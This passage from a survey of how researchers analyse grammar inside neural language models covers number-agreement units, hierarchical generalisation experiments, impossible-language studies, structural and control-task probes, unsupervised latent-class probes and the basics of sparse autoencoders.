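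The two number units need a signal for when to keep the number they have stored. To find its source, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicted, from all the hidden units, how many phrases were still open at each word. Unit 1150, one of the units with the most weight in this model, stayed active from the subject to the main verb, and then its activity dropped sharply. Its connections to the number units' forget gates were strongly positive and those to their input gates strongly negative, as needed to preserve a stored number.

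Removing the units shows that the network uses what they encode, which Elman's plots did not show. The removals used no labels for the units, but the search was scored on agreement, so it could only find units that matter for agreement. The interpretation of unit 1150 depends more on linguistics, because someone has to decide where phrases begin and end before counting the open ones. (Probes for syntax raise the same problem on a larger scale.) The evidence from the wiring does not depend on that count.

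The mechanism also led to a prediction about people. In "The kid that the dogs near the toy like is tired", the network's long-distance units store the number of *kid*, so they are not free to store the number of *dogs*. The network should therefore tend to make *like* agree with *toy*, but still make *is* agree with *kid*, although *kid* and *is* are further apart. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) tested this and found that the inner verb was harder for both networks and people, though the effect was weaker in people. Few studies of networks have produced a new and slightly surprising prediction of this kind.

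### When the examples fit two rules

Wikipedia contains some sentences with attractors, so a network trained on it has evidence about which rule is right. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, removed that evidence to see what networks would do without it. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, using sentences generated from a small grammar with 75 words. Every training question fitted both a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and a word-order rule, which moves the first auxiliary. They then tested the networks on statements for which the two rules give different questions. For "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the hierarchical rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the word-order rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

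They varied the type of recurrent unit, including the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. They also varied attention, which lets the part of the network that generates the question use the hidden states computed after each input word. Attention can select these states by position or content. The table gives the median share, over 100 training runs, of test questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary.

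| Recurrent unit | No attention | By position | By content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elman's | failed the task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Nobody designed these units with questions in mind. Part of the difference between the GRU and the LSTM seems to arise because a GRU keeps its hidden values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory cells can grow without limit, which makes counting positions easier. When McCoy and colleagues restricted the LSTM's cells in the same way, its score with attention by position rose from 0.05 to 0.43. Chance also mattered, as single runs of Elman's units with attention by content scored from 0.17 to 0.90.

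A second task showed that even the high scores did not reflect a general preference for hierarchy. After training on examples in which the subject and the nearest noun always had the same number, the networks had to put sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. All the networks in the table made the verb agree with the nearest noun almost every time.

The only network that favoured hierarchy on both tasks, with scores of 0.99 and 0.94, processed each sentence along the branches of its correct parse tree. When the researchers gave it trees that all had the same incorrect shape, the scores fell to 0.05 and 0.07. Adding brackets to an ordinary GRU's text to mark the correct parse didn't make it favour hierarchy on both tasks either. The successful network therefore had a linguistic bias, because someone had parsed every sentence for it. This bias didn't prevent the same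 network from learning the word-order rule perfectly from examples that required it.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner may need syntactic structure in its architecture to generalise as humans do, at least if it has only text. But their learners had very little text. *Coloring the blank slate*, a later paper cited in *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023), reports that first training such networks on other text gives them a bias towards hierarchy. This bias, which McCoy and colleagues had to build in, can apparently also come from data.

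### Baroni's algorithmic theories

If small differences between architectures have such effects, it makes little sense to treat a network as a neutral learner whose success shows that grammar needs no inborn knowledge. Baroni (2021) argues in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* that researchers who study grammar in networks nearly always treat them as blank slates, and are wrong to do so.

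His best example is an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni with only four training items: *aabaa* gives *b*, *bbabb* gives *a*, *aaaaa* gives *a* and *bbbbb* gives *b*. In all four, the answer could be the middle letter or the third. The two rules give different answers for *aaabaaa*, where the middle letter is *b* and the third is *a*. Transformers and LSTMs with attention strongly favoured the middle letter, while LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks strongly favoured the third.

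Baroni describes the middle-letter rule as hierarchical, but the term fits only loosely, because finding the middle of a string is very different from finding a subject. LSTMs with attention also followed word order in McCoy's experiments. So the example shows that architectures have their own biases, but a bias observed on one task may not carry over to another.

Baroni proposes treating an untrained architecture as a general theory of which grammars are possible, and the same architecture trained on English as a grammar of English. Such a theory is algorithmic because it is a procedure for judging any sentence, and it should make its own predictions. He gives the nested sentences above as an example.

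Of 514 works that cited Linzen's 2016 article, Baroni found only six in theoretical linguistics. He sees two obstacles to this work influencing the field. One is that most studies only check whether networks reproduce what linguists already know. The other is that researchers don't commit to their models. At a 2018 workshop on analysing language networks, 12 of the 13 relevant papers studied LSTMs. Two years later all nine studied transformers, and none gave a linguistic reason for the change. Engineers had adopted transformers because they worked well in applications such as translation, so the architecture isn't an ad hoc device for getting agreement right. But linguists can hardly be expected to take a theory seriously if its central assumptions change whenever engineers find a better architecture for translation.

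### Impossible languages

One way to discover a learner's biases is to see what it learns badly. In 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They meant that a model would learn a language no human could acquire just as readily as it learns English, so linguists could learn nothing about people from it. Researchers can train a network on an impossible language, which, as *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) points out, they cannot do with children.

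Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, made several such languages by altering a collection of English text about as large as a child's experience of language. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch five times on each. Some languages shuffled the words of every sentence, at random or in a fixed order that depended only on the sentence's length. Others reversed all or part of each sentence. In WordHop, a marker for the verb's number appears four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". A control language, NoHop, puts the marker directly after the verb.

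They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so a lower value means better prediction. Random shuffles were the hardest to learn, then fixed shuffles of whole sentences, then shuffles within small windows. Reversed English was much closer in difficulty to its control, and the languages with displaced markers were almost as easy as their control. In a closer test, GPT-2 predicted the markers better in NoHop than in WordHop, though it learned both. Unaltered English, or its nearest equivalent, was easiest in each group.

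This refutes the claim in its absolute form, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has a bias towards human grammar. Kallini and colleagues suspect that the bias is towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together. That would account for most of their results. Reversing a sentence, which keeps every pair of words the same distance apart, did little harm. Shuffling the whole sentence in a fixed way, which scatters neighbouring words, did a lot of harm. Moving one marker by four words did a small amount.

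A linguistic bias is one that can be stated only in terms such as *phrase* or *subject*. Locality is not linguistic in this sense, and it would be just as useful for predicting the weather, since tomorrow's weather resembles today's more than last month's. Locality suits language, but nobody put it into GPT-2 for that reason, and it would not lead a learner to prefer rules about phrases to rules based on counting words.

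Comparing WordHop with NoHop cannot separate the two kinds of bias. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the comparison is between a rule based on counting and one based on adjacency. Linguists find it striking that languages have many long-distance rules based on phrases and none based on counting. Hunter suggests a rival to WordHop in which the marker follows the verb's object. WordHop has "He clean the bookshelf with glee S", and the new language would have "He clean the bookshelf S with glee". Both separate the marker from the verb, so a preference for the phrase-based rule would be harder to attribute to locality if the distances were similar on average. However, someone would have to identify the object in every sentence to create the training data, which would introduce linguistic categories.

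### Other languages and larger models

Results from other languages are mixed. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 mostly learned natural languages better than their own impossible variants, but did not learn every natural language better than every impossible one. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine languages and found that in most cases it learned the impossible variant just as easily, and sometimes more easily. The model's scores differed far more between Finnish and Italian, for example, than between Italian and altered Italian. The computing time they report suggests one run per dataset, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be.

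Ziv and colleagues count a language as impossible only if it violates an inborn, specifically linguistic bias. They exclude tendencies that general learning could produce, such as a consistent order of heads and modifiers. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) studied such tendencies in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* They trained models on versions of English and Japanese with unusual but possible word orders. The models often learned these versions more slowly, though on some measures they ended up equally good. This suggests that some patterns common across the world's languages may come from biases that are not specific to language.

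Other critics object to the whole comparison. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the languages GPT-2 finds hard are either more complex or so random that there is little or nothing to learn. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) adds that linguists have no settled theory of which languages are impossible, so any ranking of them is arbitrary. This second objection is also a problem for Chomsky, whose claim relies on the same distinction.

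In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to their critics, Futrell and Mahowald note that people in a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues learned impossible rules added to Italian about as fast and as accurately as real ones. Humans can therefore show the same behavior that is supposed to disqualify networks. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that the brain processes the two kinds of rule differently, which learning curves would not reveal. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that the biases needed for language may be softer than linguists assumed and need not be specific to language.

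If such biases are missing, a designer can try to add them. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) gives transformers starting weights intended to favour human-like structure and trains them on three of Kallini's languages. In at least one comparison, the impossible language was still the easier one under every condition tested, which suggests that adding a linguistic bias on purpose is not straightforward.

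GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on an impossible language than on its control.

| Model | Weights | Fixed shuffle | WordHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | 58.3% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 21.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 39.3% | 14.5% |
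| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 36.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 17.0% | 1.2% |

Jia and colleagues attribute the shrinking gap to size, and argue that larger models depend less on syntax and more on meaning. The gap does shrink with size within each family, but the smallest Qwen model has a much smaller gap than a Llama model six times its size, so something else matters more, perhaps the training text or the tokenizer. The Qwen and Llama models had also been trained on trillions of words of ordinary text before any altered English. A model already trained on English has only the alteration to learn, so its success shows how well it adapts rather than which languages it would have learned easily at the start. Measuring the latter would require training large models from scratch on each language, as Kallini and colleagues did with a small one.

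## Syntactic probes and the choice of grammar they look for

Lakretz and colleagues found their phrase-tracking unit with the help of a probe, the linear model described earlier. Barez and colleagues write that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in networks. Much of that catalogue concerns grammar.

To train a probe for word classes, a researcher runs sentences through a trained network without changing its weights and saves the hidden state at each word. The sentences usually come from a treebank, so each word already has a label such as noun or verb. A linear probe has a list of weights for each class. It multiplies the hidden state by each list, adds up the results, and picks the class with the highest total. Training adjusts the probe's weights until its choices match the linguists' labels as closely as possible. The researcher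 then tests the probe on new sentences.

A probe of this kind can't reveal categories that its treebank lacks. If the treebank has 45 word classes, the probe has 45 outputs, and it will sort every word into one of them even if the network groups words differently. Its accuracy may be high anyway if the two groupings overlap. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that probes detect correlations rather than causes, so a network may never use the information that a probe reads from it.

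### A tree as a set of distances

A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to another word, its head, except for one word at the top, the root. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether hidden states contain whole dependency trees. They described each tree by the distances between its words, where the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Joining the words that are one link apart rebuilds the tree.

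Their structural probe is a linear transformation *B*, a table of weights that turns each hidden state into a new list of numbers. If *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the hidden states of two words, the squared distance between them after the transformation is

*d*(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)² = (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))ᵀ(*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)).

The probe subtracts one hidden state from the other, applies *B* to the difference, and sums the squares of the resulting numbers. Training adjusts *B* to make this sum as close as possible to the distance in the tree for every pair of words in every training sentence.

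In the sentence "Wait for Mary", Universal Dependencies (UD), an annotation scheme that linguists have applied to many languages, attaches *Mary* to *wait* and *for* to *Mary*. Suppose the network's hidden state for each word has only three numbers: (0, 0, 0) for *wait*, (1, 1, 1) for *for* and (1, 0, 3) for *Mary*.

| Pair | Distance in the UD tree | Squared distance, all three numbers | Squared distance, first two numbers |
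|---|---|---|---|
| wait, for | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| for, Mary | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| wait, Mary | 1 | 10 | 1 |

A program turns distances into a tree by picking the links that join all the words with the smallest total distance. With all three numbers, it links *wait* to *for* and *for* to *Mary*, which is wrong under UD. If *B* drops the third number, the distances match the UD tree exactly and the program finds the correct links.

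Hewitt and Manning report that squared distances worked better in practice than ordinary ones. This may be because ordinary distances would require a head with three dependents to lie midway between every two of them, which is impossible. Squared distances avoid this problem because each link can run at right angles to all the others, so that, by Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of the links between two words add up to the squared distance between them.

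Distances don't say which end of a link is the head, so a second probe predicts each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root, from the squared length of its transformed hidden state. In the example, the first two numbers give 0 for *wait*, 1 for *Mary* and 2 for *for*, which are the correct depths. (Hewitt and Manning trained a separate *B* for this.)

They tested the probe on BERT and ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, using Wall Street Journal sentences annotated in an older scheme, Stanford Dependencies. The score is the percentage of links recovered, ignoring direction.

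| Source of the tree | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| linking each word to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, mixed by an untrained layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

BERT-large's hidden state has 1,024 numbers per word, but the probe did no better when *B* produced more than 64 or 128.

Hewitt and Manning fitted *B* to the parse trees of tens of thousands of annotated sentences, although neither network had been trained on any trees. For BERT-large, *B* can contain about a million weights. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, his introduction to the method, Hewitt concedes that a probe doesn't show whether a network has learned something, only whether the network encodes it "in a manner extractable by my probe".

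### Random weights and random labels

The untrained layer in the table was Hewitt and Manning's random-weights control. It mixes information from neighbouring words as a trained LSTM would, but nothing has taught it which information matters. It still allowed the probe to recover 59.8 per cent of the links, mostly by making small changes to the chain that links each word to the next. BERT-large's lead is therefore about 23 points, not 82. The control is not completely untrained, though, because the word vectors that went into the random layer came from the trained ELMo. (Sparse autoencoders need this control too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that they produce apparently meaningful features even from random networks.)

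Another control keeps the network and changes the labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe could learn that *walk* is a verb by recognising the word, without the network having encoded anything about verbs. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of the 45 in the treebank, so *walk* might be labelled a preposition wherever it appears. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to memorise the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

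| Hidden states | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| untrained layer | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it learned random labels almost as well as real ones. The last two rows show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to what training added. On real labels, the probe was only 0.3 points more accurate with ELMo's second layer than with the untrained layer. But random labels were much harder to learn from the second layer, which suggests that word identity is harder to read from that layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must have relied on something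 else, produced by training, to reach about the same accuracy on real labels.

Results were less encouraging for finding each word's head. The control task uses invented heads, with each word always attached to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last, by a random choice made once for that word. A simple probe on ELMo's first layer scored 89.0 per cent on the real heads and 82.4 on the invented ones. With a hidden layer, the probe did slightly better on the invented heads.

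The two probes also made different errors. In the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", the treebank tags *Systems* as a singular proper noun. The probe with 1,000 hidden units often labelled such words as plural proper nouns, a mistake the linear probe made much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the more flexible probe combined two separate features in the network's representations, one for plurality and one for being a name, into the category of plural proper noun.

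Selectivity is measured by giving words random labels, which shows only how easily a probe can memorise words. A probe can therefore be selective and still use other shortcuts, such as the knowledge that dogs tend to bark.

### Trees for nonsense

Gulordava and colleagues had removed that shortcut from the agreement test by filling sentences with unrelated words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) did something similar for probes in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* They trained probes on ordinary English, then tested them on treebank sentences after replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pronounceable non-words that had suitable endings. These "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, kept the same correct trees as the originals.

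They used the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. A probe trained to get the links right lost 15.4 percentage points on average. BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined fixed word vectors with word positions, so a good part of what the probe recovered didn't depend on familiar words.

The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that gives every sentence of the same length the same tree. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

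They don't conclude that the networks lack syntax, because the probes were trained only on sentences with ordinary meanings and may have learned to rely on meaning even where the hidden states offered a purer signal of syntax. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but that would have required more invented words than were available. Tokenization might also have lowered the scores, as it might in any test with invented words.

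Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also point out that the task covers little of syntax. Five words can form only 125 different trees if the links have no direction or label, but just over a billion with directions and 36 possible labels. A probe that does well on the undirected, unlabelled trees may have learned which of a few shapes are common.

### Another tree for the same sentence

"Wait for Mary" has a second reasonable analysis. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), an alternative to UD, attaches *for* to *wait* and *Mary* to *for*. UD favors direct links between content words because these are more likely to have a counterpart in a language that uses a case ending instead of a preposition. SUD gives function words a larger role to bring out such differences between languages.

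Under SUD, the distance from *wait* to *for* is 1 and the distance from *wait* to *Mary* is 2. The invented hidden states above fit this tree as well as the other if *B* instead outputs the first number and then the first number minus the second. *Wait* becomes (0, 0), *for* becomes (1, 0) and *Mary* becomes (1, 1), and the squared distances match the SUD tree exactly. A perfect fit to one grammar therefore doesn't exclude a perfect fit to another. One scheme can fit better than the other only over many sentences, because the same *B* has to work for all of them.

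Hewitt and Manning argued that probing for distances rather than heads helps to avoid "somewhat arbitrary decisions" about prepositions and auxiliaries. This is only partly right, because UD and SUD also disagree about the distances between words in "Wait for Mary". The scheme they used, Stanford Dependencies, links a noun to its preposition, as SUD does, but makes auxiliaries depend on the main verb, as UD does. BERT's score of 82.5 per cent therefore measures agreement with this mixture of the two schemes.

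Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared the two schemes by fitting distance and depth probes to multilingual BERT and to ELMo models in 13 languages, once with UD trees and once with SUD versions of the same trees. In BERT, the probes scored 3 points higher with UD in the seventh layer and 4 points higher in a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese the difference exceeded 10 points in some layers. Probes for Basque and Turkish, and to a lesser extent Finnish, tended to score higher with SUD, mainly in the first and last layers.

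Much of this follows from the shape of the trees. SUD trees are taller because SUD inserts function words between content words. The longest path down from the root averages 5.91 links in SUD and 4.20 in UD. Japanese trees nearly double in height, from 4.40 in UD to 8.18 in SUD. Korean trees hardly change, and neither scheme had a clear advantage in Korean. Across the languages, the extra height of the SUD trees correlated with UD's lead at 0.82.

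Kulmizev and colleagues also trained full parsers on top of BERT, to test whether SUD trees were simply harder to learn. The parsers reached 89.9 per cent for UD and 89.6 for SUD, not a significant difference. But training could change BERT's weights, and the parsers could use a more flexible method of reading out trees. The results therefore show that BERT is a good starting point for either grammar, but not that its original hidden states held both equally well.

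The preference for UD is best read as showing only that, in most of these languages, UD's distances are easier to match when a linear transformation turns hidden states into squared distances. This could be because the networks place related content words close together, which would be an interesting discovery, or because the probe fits flat trees more easily, regardless of what the trees represent. Fitting probes for both schemes to an untrained network would help to separate these explanations, and so would comparing UD with deliberately wrong trees of the same height. The preference doesn't make UD the better theory of grammar, and a third scheme might fit better than either.

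### Taking away the names of the classes

The structural probe's output contains some information about types of link, even though the probe is trained without labels for them. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) examines the transformed hidden states rather than only the distances. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) write in *Asking without Telling* that this work found signs of grammatical relations the probe had not been trained to find, and they tried to make this kind of discovery systematic.

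The cluster analyses of the 1980s needed no labels, but they gave the analyst little control over what the clusters captured. Clusters of hidden states often reflect which word is present rather than anything grammatical. Latent subclass learning steers the analysis with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase is a named entity (a particular person, place, date or similar item). It must then find the kinds of entity without labels for them.

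An ordinary yes-or-no probe has one list of weights. The new one has *N* lists, with *N* set to 32, and the probability of a "yes" for the input *x* is

*P*(yes | *x*) = σ(log Σᵢ e^(*W*ᵢ*x*)),

where *W*ᵢ is the *i*th list of weights and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Each list gives the input a score, and a single high score is enough for a "yes". Suppose there were only three lists, with scores of 2, 0 and −1. Raising e to each score gives 7.39, 1 and 0.37, which add up to 8.76. The formula then simplifies to 8.76/(8.76 + 1), or about 0.90. The first list supplied 84 per cent of the sum, so the input goes into class 1.

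Training corrects only the probe's yes-or-no answer, not its choice of class, so a class can specialise in people or dates only if the hidden states make that division easy. But the probe can also answer correctly while putting everything into one class, so Michael and colleagues added two penalties, known as regularisers. The first is log *N* minus the entropy of the average class assignment, which is lowest when all the classes are used equally. The second is the average entropy of the individual assignments, which is lowest when each input clearly belongs to one class.

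They compared the classes with human labels using B-cubed. For each item, precision is the share of its class that has the same human label, and recall is the share of items with that label that are in its class. The F1 score combines average precision and average recall. The table gives their BERT-large results from the stage when they were choosing settings. The dependency task was to tell whether two words were linked in a UD tree.

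| Method | Named entities | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| trained on the human labels | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| latent classes, both penalties | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| latent classes, no penalties | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| everything in one class | 0.23 | 0.11 |

A baseline that puts everything in one class still earns some credit, because its recall is perfect. The latent classes closed about 39 per cent of the gap between this baseline and the labelled probe for named entities, but only 15 per cent for dependencies. BERT-large's hidden states therefore separate some kinds of name even when the probe isn't given the labels. For grammatical relations, most of an ordinary probe's agreement with UD appears only when it is trained on the labels.

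The scores behind this average vary widely between types. In the main experiment, one set of classes from BERT matched dates with a score of 0.70, while ELMo's best match was people, at 0.81. Languages, laws and events scored 0.03 or less in both networks. BERT tended to group people with countries and nationalities, perhaps because its tokenizer breaks up rare names.

Some of the divisions were new. The human labels separate cardinal numbers, such as *three*, from ordinals, such as *third*, but both networks grouped small cardinals with ordinals and separated them from numbers above about seven. A probe trained on the human labels could not have detected this grouping because it had no class for small numbers. The method also split the main semantic roles, such as the one who acts, into finer ones. Linguists have proposed finer roles too, so this division may not be an error.

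For two other tasks, the full network's F1 scores were no better, or only marginally better, than those from BERT's word vectors without any context. For semantic roles, the full network scored 0.24 and the word vectors 0.26. This comparison is misleading because the word vectors effectively produced fewer than three classes, and large classes raise F1 by increasing recall. On a measure that corrects for chance, the word vectors' classes contained almost no information about the human ones.

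### What the method still assumes

Even without labels, the method still depends on linguists' decisions. For dependencies, deciding whether two words are linked already involves most of UD's analysis. The positive examples are pairs that UD links, so they would include *wait* and *Mary* but not *wait* and *for*. SUD would have supplied different pairs, and the method might then have found different classes. For named entities, someone had to mark which phrases count. The choice of negative examples matters too, because a distinction is useful to the probe only if it helps to separate the positives from those particular negatives.

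The penalties favour classes that are equal in size and don't overlap, but a network's own categories need not have either property. Each penalty also failed when used alone on named entities. With only the penalty for unequal size, the probe spread every item over nearly all 32 classes, which used the classes equally but didn't separate the items. With only the penalty for overlap, it put everything into one class. Michael and colleagues introduced the penalties to prevent an "uninteresting" result, which is close to the definition of an ad hoc principle. The penalties do have some independent support, because at equal strength they amount to maximising the mutual information between inputs and classes, a general aim that involves no linguistics.

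The strength of the penalties is harder to defend. Michael and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best agreement with the human labels. The labels they had removed from training therefore still influenced the probe, though far less than they influence an ordinary one.

The number of classes is less of a worry, because the method ended up using fewer than the 32 available, and larger numbers gave similar results in early trials.

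Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity and low power. Recovering a familiar category such as dates is good evidence that the category is prominent in the hidden states, because the probe was not given the category in advance. But the hidden states may still contain a category that the test misses, so the low score for dependencies is at most weak evidence against the idea that BERT represents grammatical relations.

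### Probes in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used models that are now small and old. Recent work also relies on models with public weights, because probing needs access to hidden states, and the largest models in the studies below have six or seven billion parameters. The leading models are much larger, and the results may not carry over to them.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes recovered links far better than the raw hidden states did, but they were biased towards linking words that stand close together. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For links ten levels deep in a tree, the probes did no better than the raw hidden states.

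A word's predictability made little difference. This does not contradict the Jabberwocky results, because a word that is surprising in its context can still be familiar, while an invented word is unfamiliar in any context.

They also tested a newer design, the polar probe from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024). The paper points out that squared distances were never meant to show a link's presence, type and direction all at once. The polar probe uses angles as well as distances, with the angle giving the type of relation. Its accuracy fell more slowly as the words moved apart, so part of the bias towards nearby words comes from the choice of probe.

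In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored 42 grammatical relations separately in five models, from BERT to GPT-J. Passive auxiliaries and fixed multi-word expressions were among the easiest to recover. The hardest kind of relation was the one that links *burned* and *forgot* in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Three properties of a relation accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in BERT's scores: how far apart its words usually are, how much that distance varies, and how diverse its heads are.

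Vigneaux and colleagues measure diversity with an entropy that counts similar words as partly the same. Two equally common and unrelated heads give 1 bit, but if their vectors have a similarity of 0.5, the figure falls to about 0.4. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra bit. If a network represented "object of" as a fully abstract relation, the similarity of the verbs shouldn't matter. Vigneaux and colleagues therefore see the effect as a limit on abstraction, though it could also be a limit of the linear probe.

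The study included an unusually good control, a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with the words shuffled. Such a network can learn which words occur together but not their order, and it showed none of the main results. A network with random weights would have ruled out much less as a control. The result also limits Thornton's argument, because co-occurrence alone evidently doesn't produce the pattern.

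Researchers also still use selectivity. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in tests on Chinese, the selectivity of a linear probe for inflection in Qwen2.5-7B rises from 0.05 at the first layer to 0.41 at the last. The selectivity of a probe for a word's dictionary form stays near zero at every layer, presumably because identifying that form means recognising the word.

The grammatical categories that studies look for have changed less than the models. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (November 2026) still takes its 16 word classes and 30 grammatical relations from Universal Dependencies, after leaving out five relations with too few examples. Its analysis would therefore not detect a language model organising its sentences around one of those five.

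It is also unclear how well probe scores measure a model's command of grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared structural probes with BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Across many models, probe accuracy did not explain the test results. However, the accuracy of a control probe, trained on a task unrelated to grammar, correlated strongly with results on the part of the test covering irregular word forms.

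## Sparse autoencoders and the assumptions inside unsupervised analysis

A probe can find only the categories that someone has labelled in advance. In recent years many researchers have tried to do without labels by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split hidden states into parts, and then inspecting those parts. Most of the enthusiasm came from outside computational linguistics.

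### Two research communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that study the insides of language models. The older group formed in computational linguistics from about 2016 and used probes, attention maps and studies of single units, such as Lakretz's, to look for linguistic structure. The other began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined its name, "mechanistic interpretability", for a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 and 2021. He wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a decision.

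Olah's group turned to language models in 2021. Many newcomers joined because they feared such models could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many computational linguists didn't know it existed. When the groups met at conferences, some linguists complained that the newcomers were reinventing old methods.

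According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers also repeated old arguments about whether a finding showed causation or only correlation, whether to look for simple features or larger subnetworks, and how flexible a method may be before it creates the structure it reports. Hewitt and Liang had measured this last problem with their control tasks. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the sparse autoencoder as a probe without labels, and think many objections to probes also apply to it. Saphra's research belongs to the older tradition, which may have influenced the account, but the parallels are easy to check.

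The method itself is older than either group's interest in it. Barez and colleagues trace it to work on sparse coding in the 1990s.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Distributed representations are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In a small language model, for example, one unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

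*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) describes two hypotheses about how networks represent concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and that a hidden state is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. The superposition hypothesis is that a network can store more concepts than it has units, as long as few of them are present at once. The directions then have to overlap, because a space with 1,000 dimensions can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another.

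If both hypotheses are true, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large collection of hidden states. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps:

*a* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), *x̂* = *Da* + *c*.

The encoder multiplies the hidden state *x* by a table of weights *W*, adds the constants *b*, and replaces every negative result with zero. This gives *a*, the activations of the features. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as *x̂*, by adding up the directions stored in the dictionary *D*, each multiplied by its feature's activation, and a constant *c*. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

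‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *a*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The dictionary usually has many more features than the hidden state has numbers, often 32 times as many. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) explain in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* that without the penalty, an autoencoder of that size could copy each number of the hidden state into its own feature and leave the rest of the dictionary unused.

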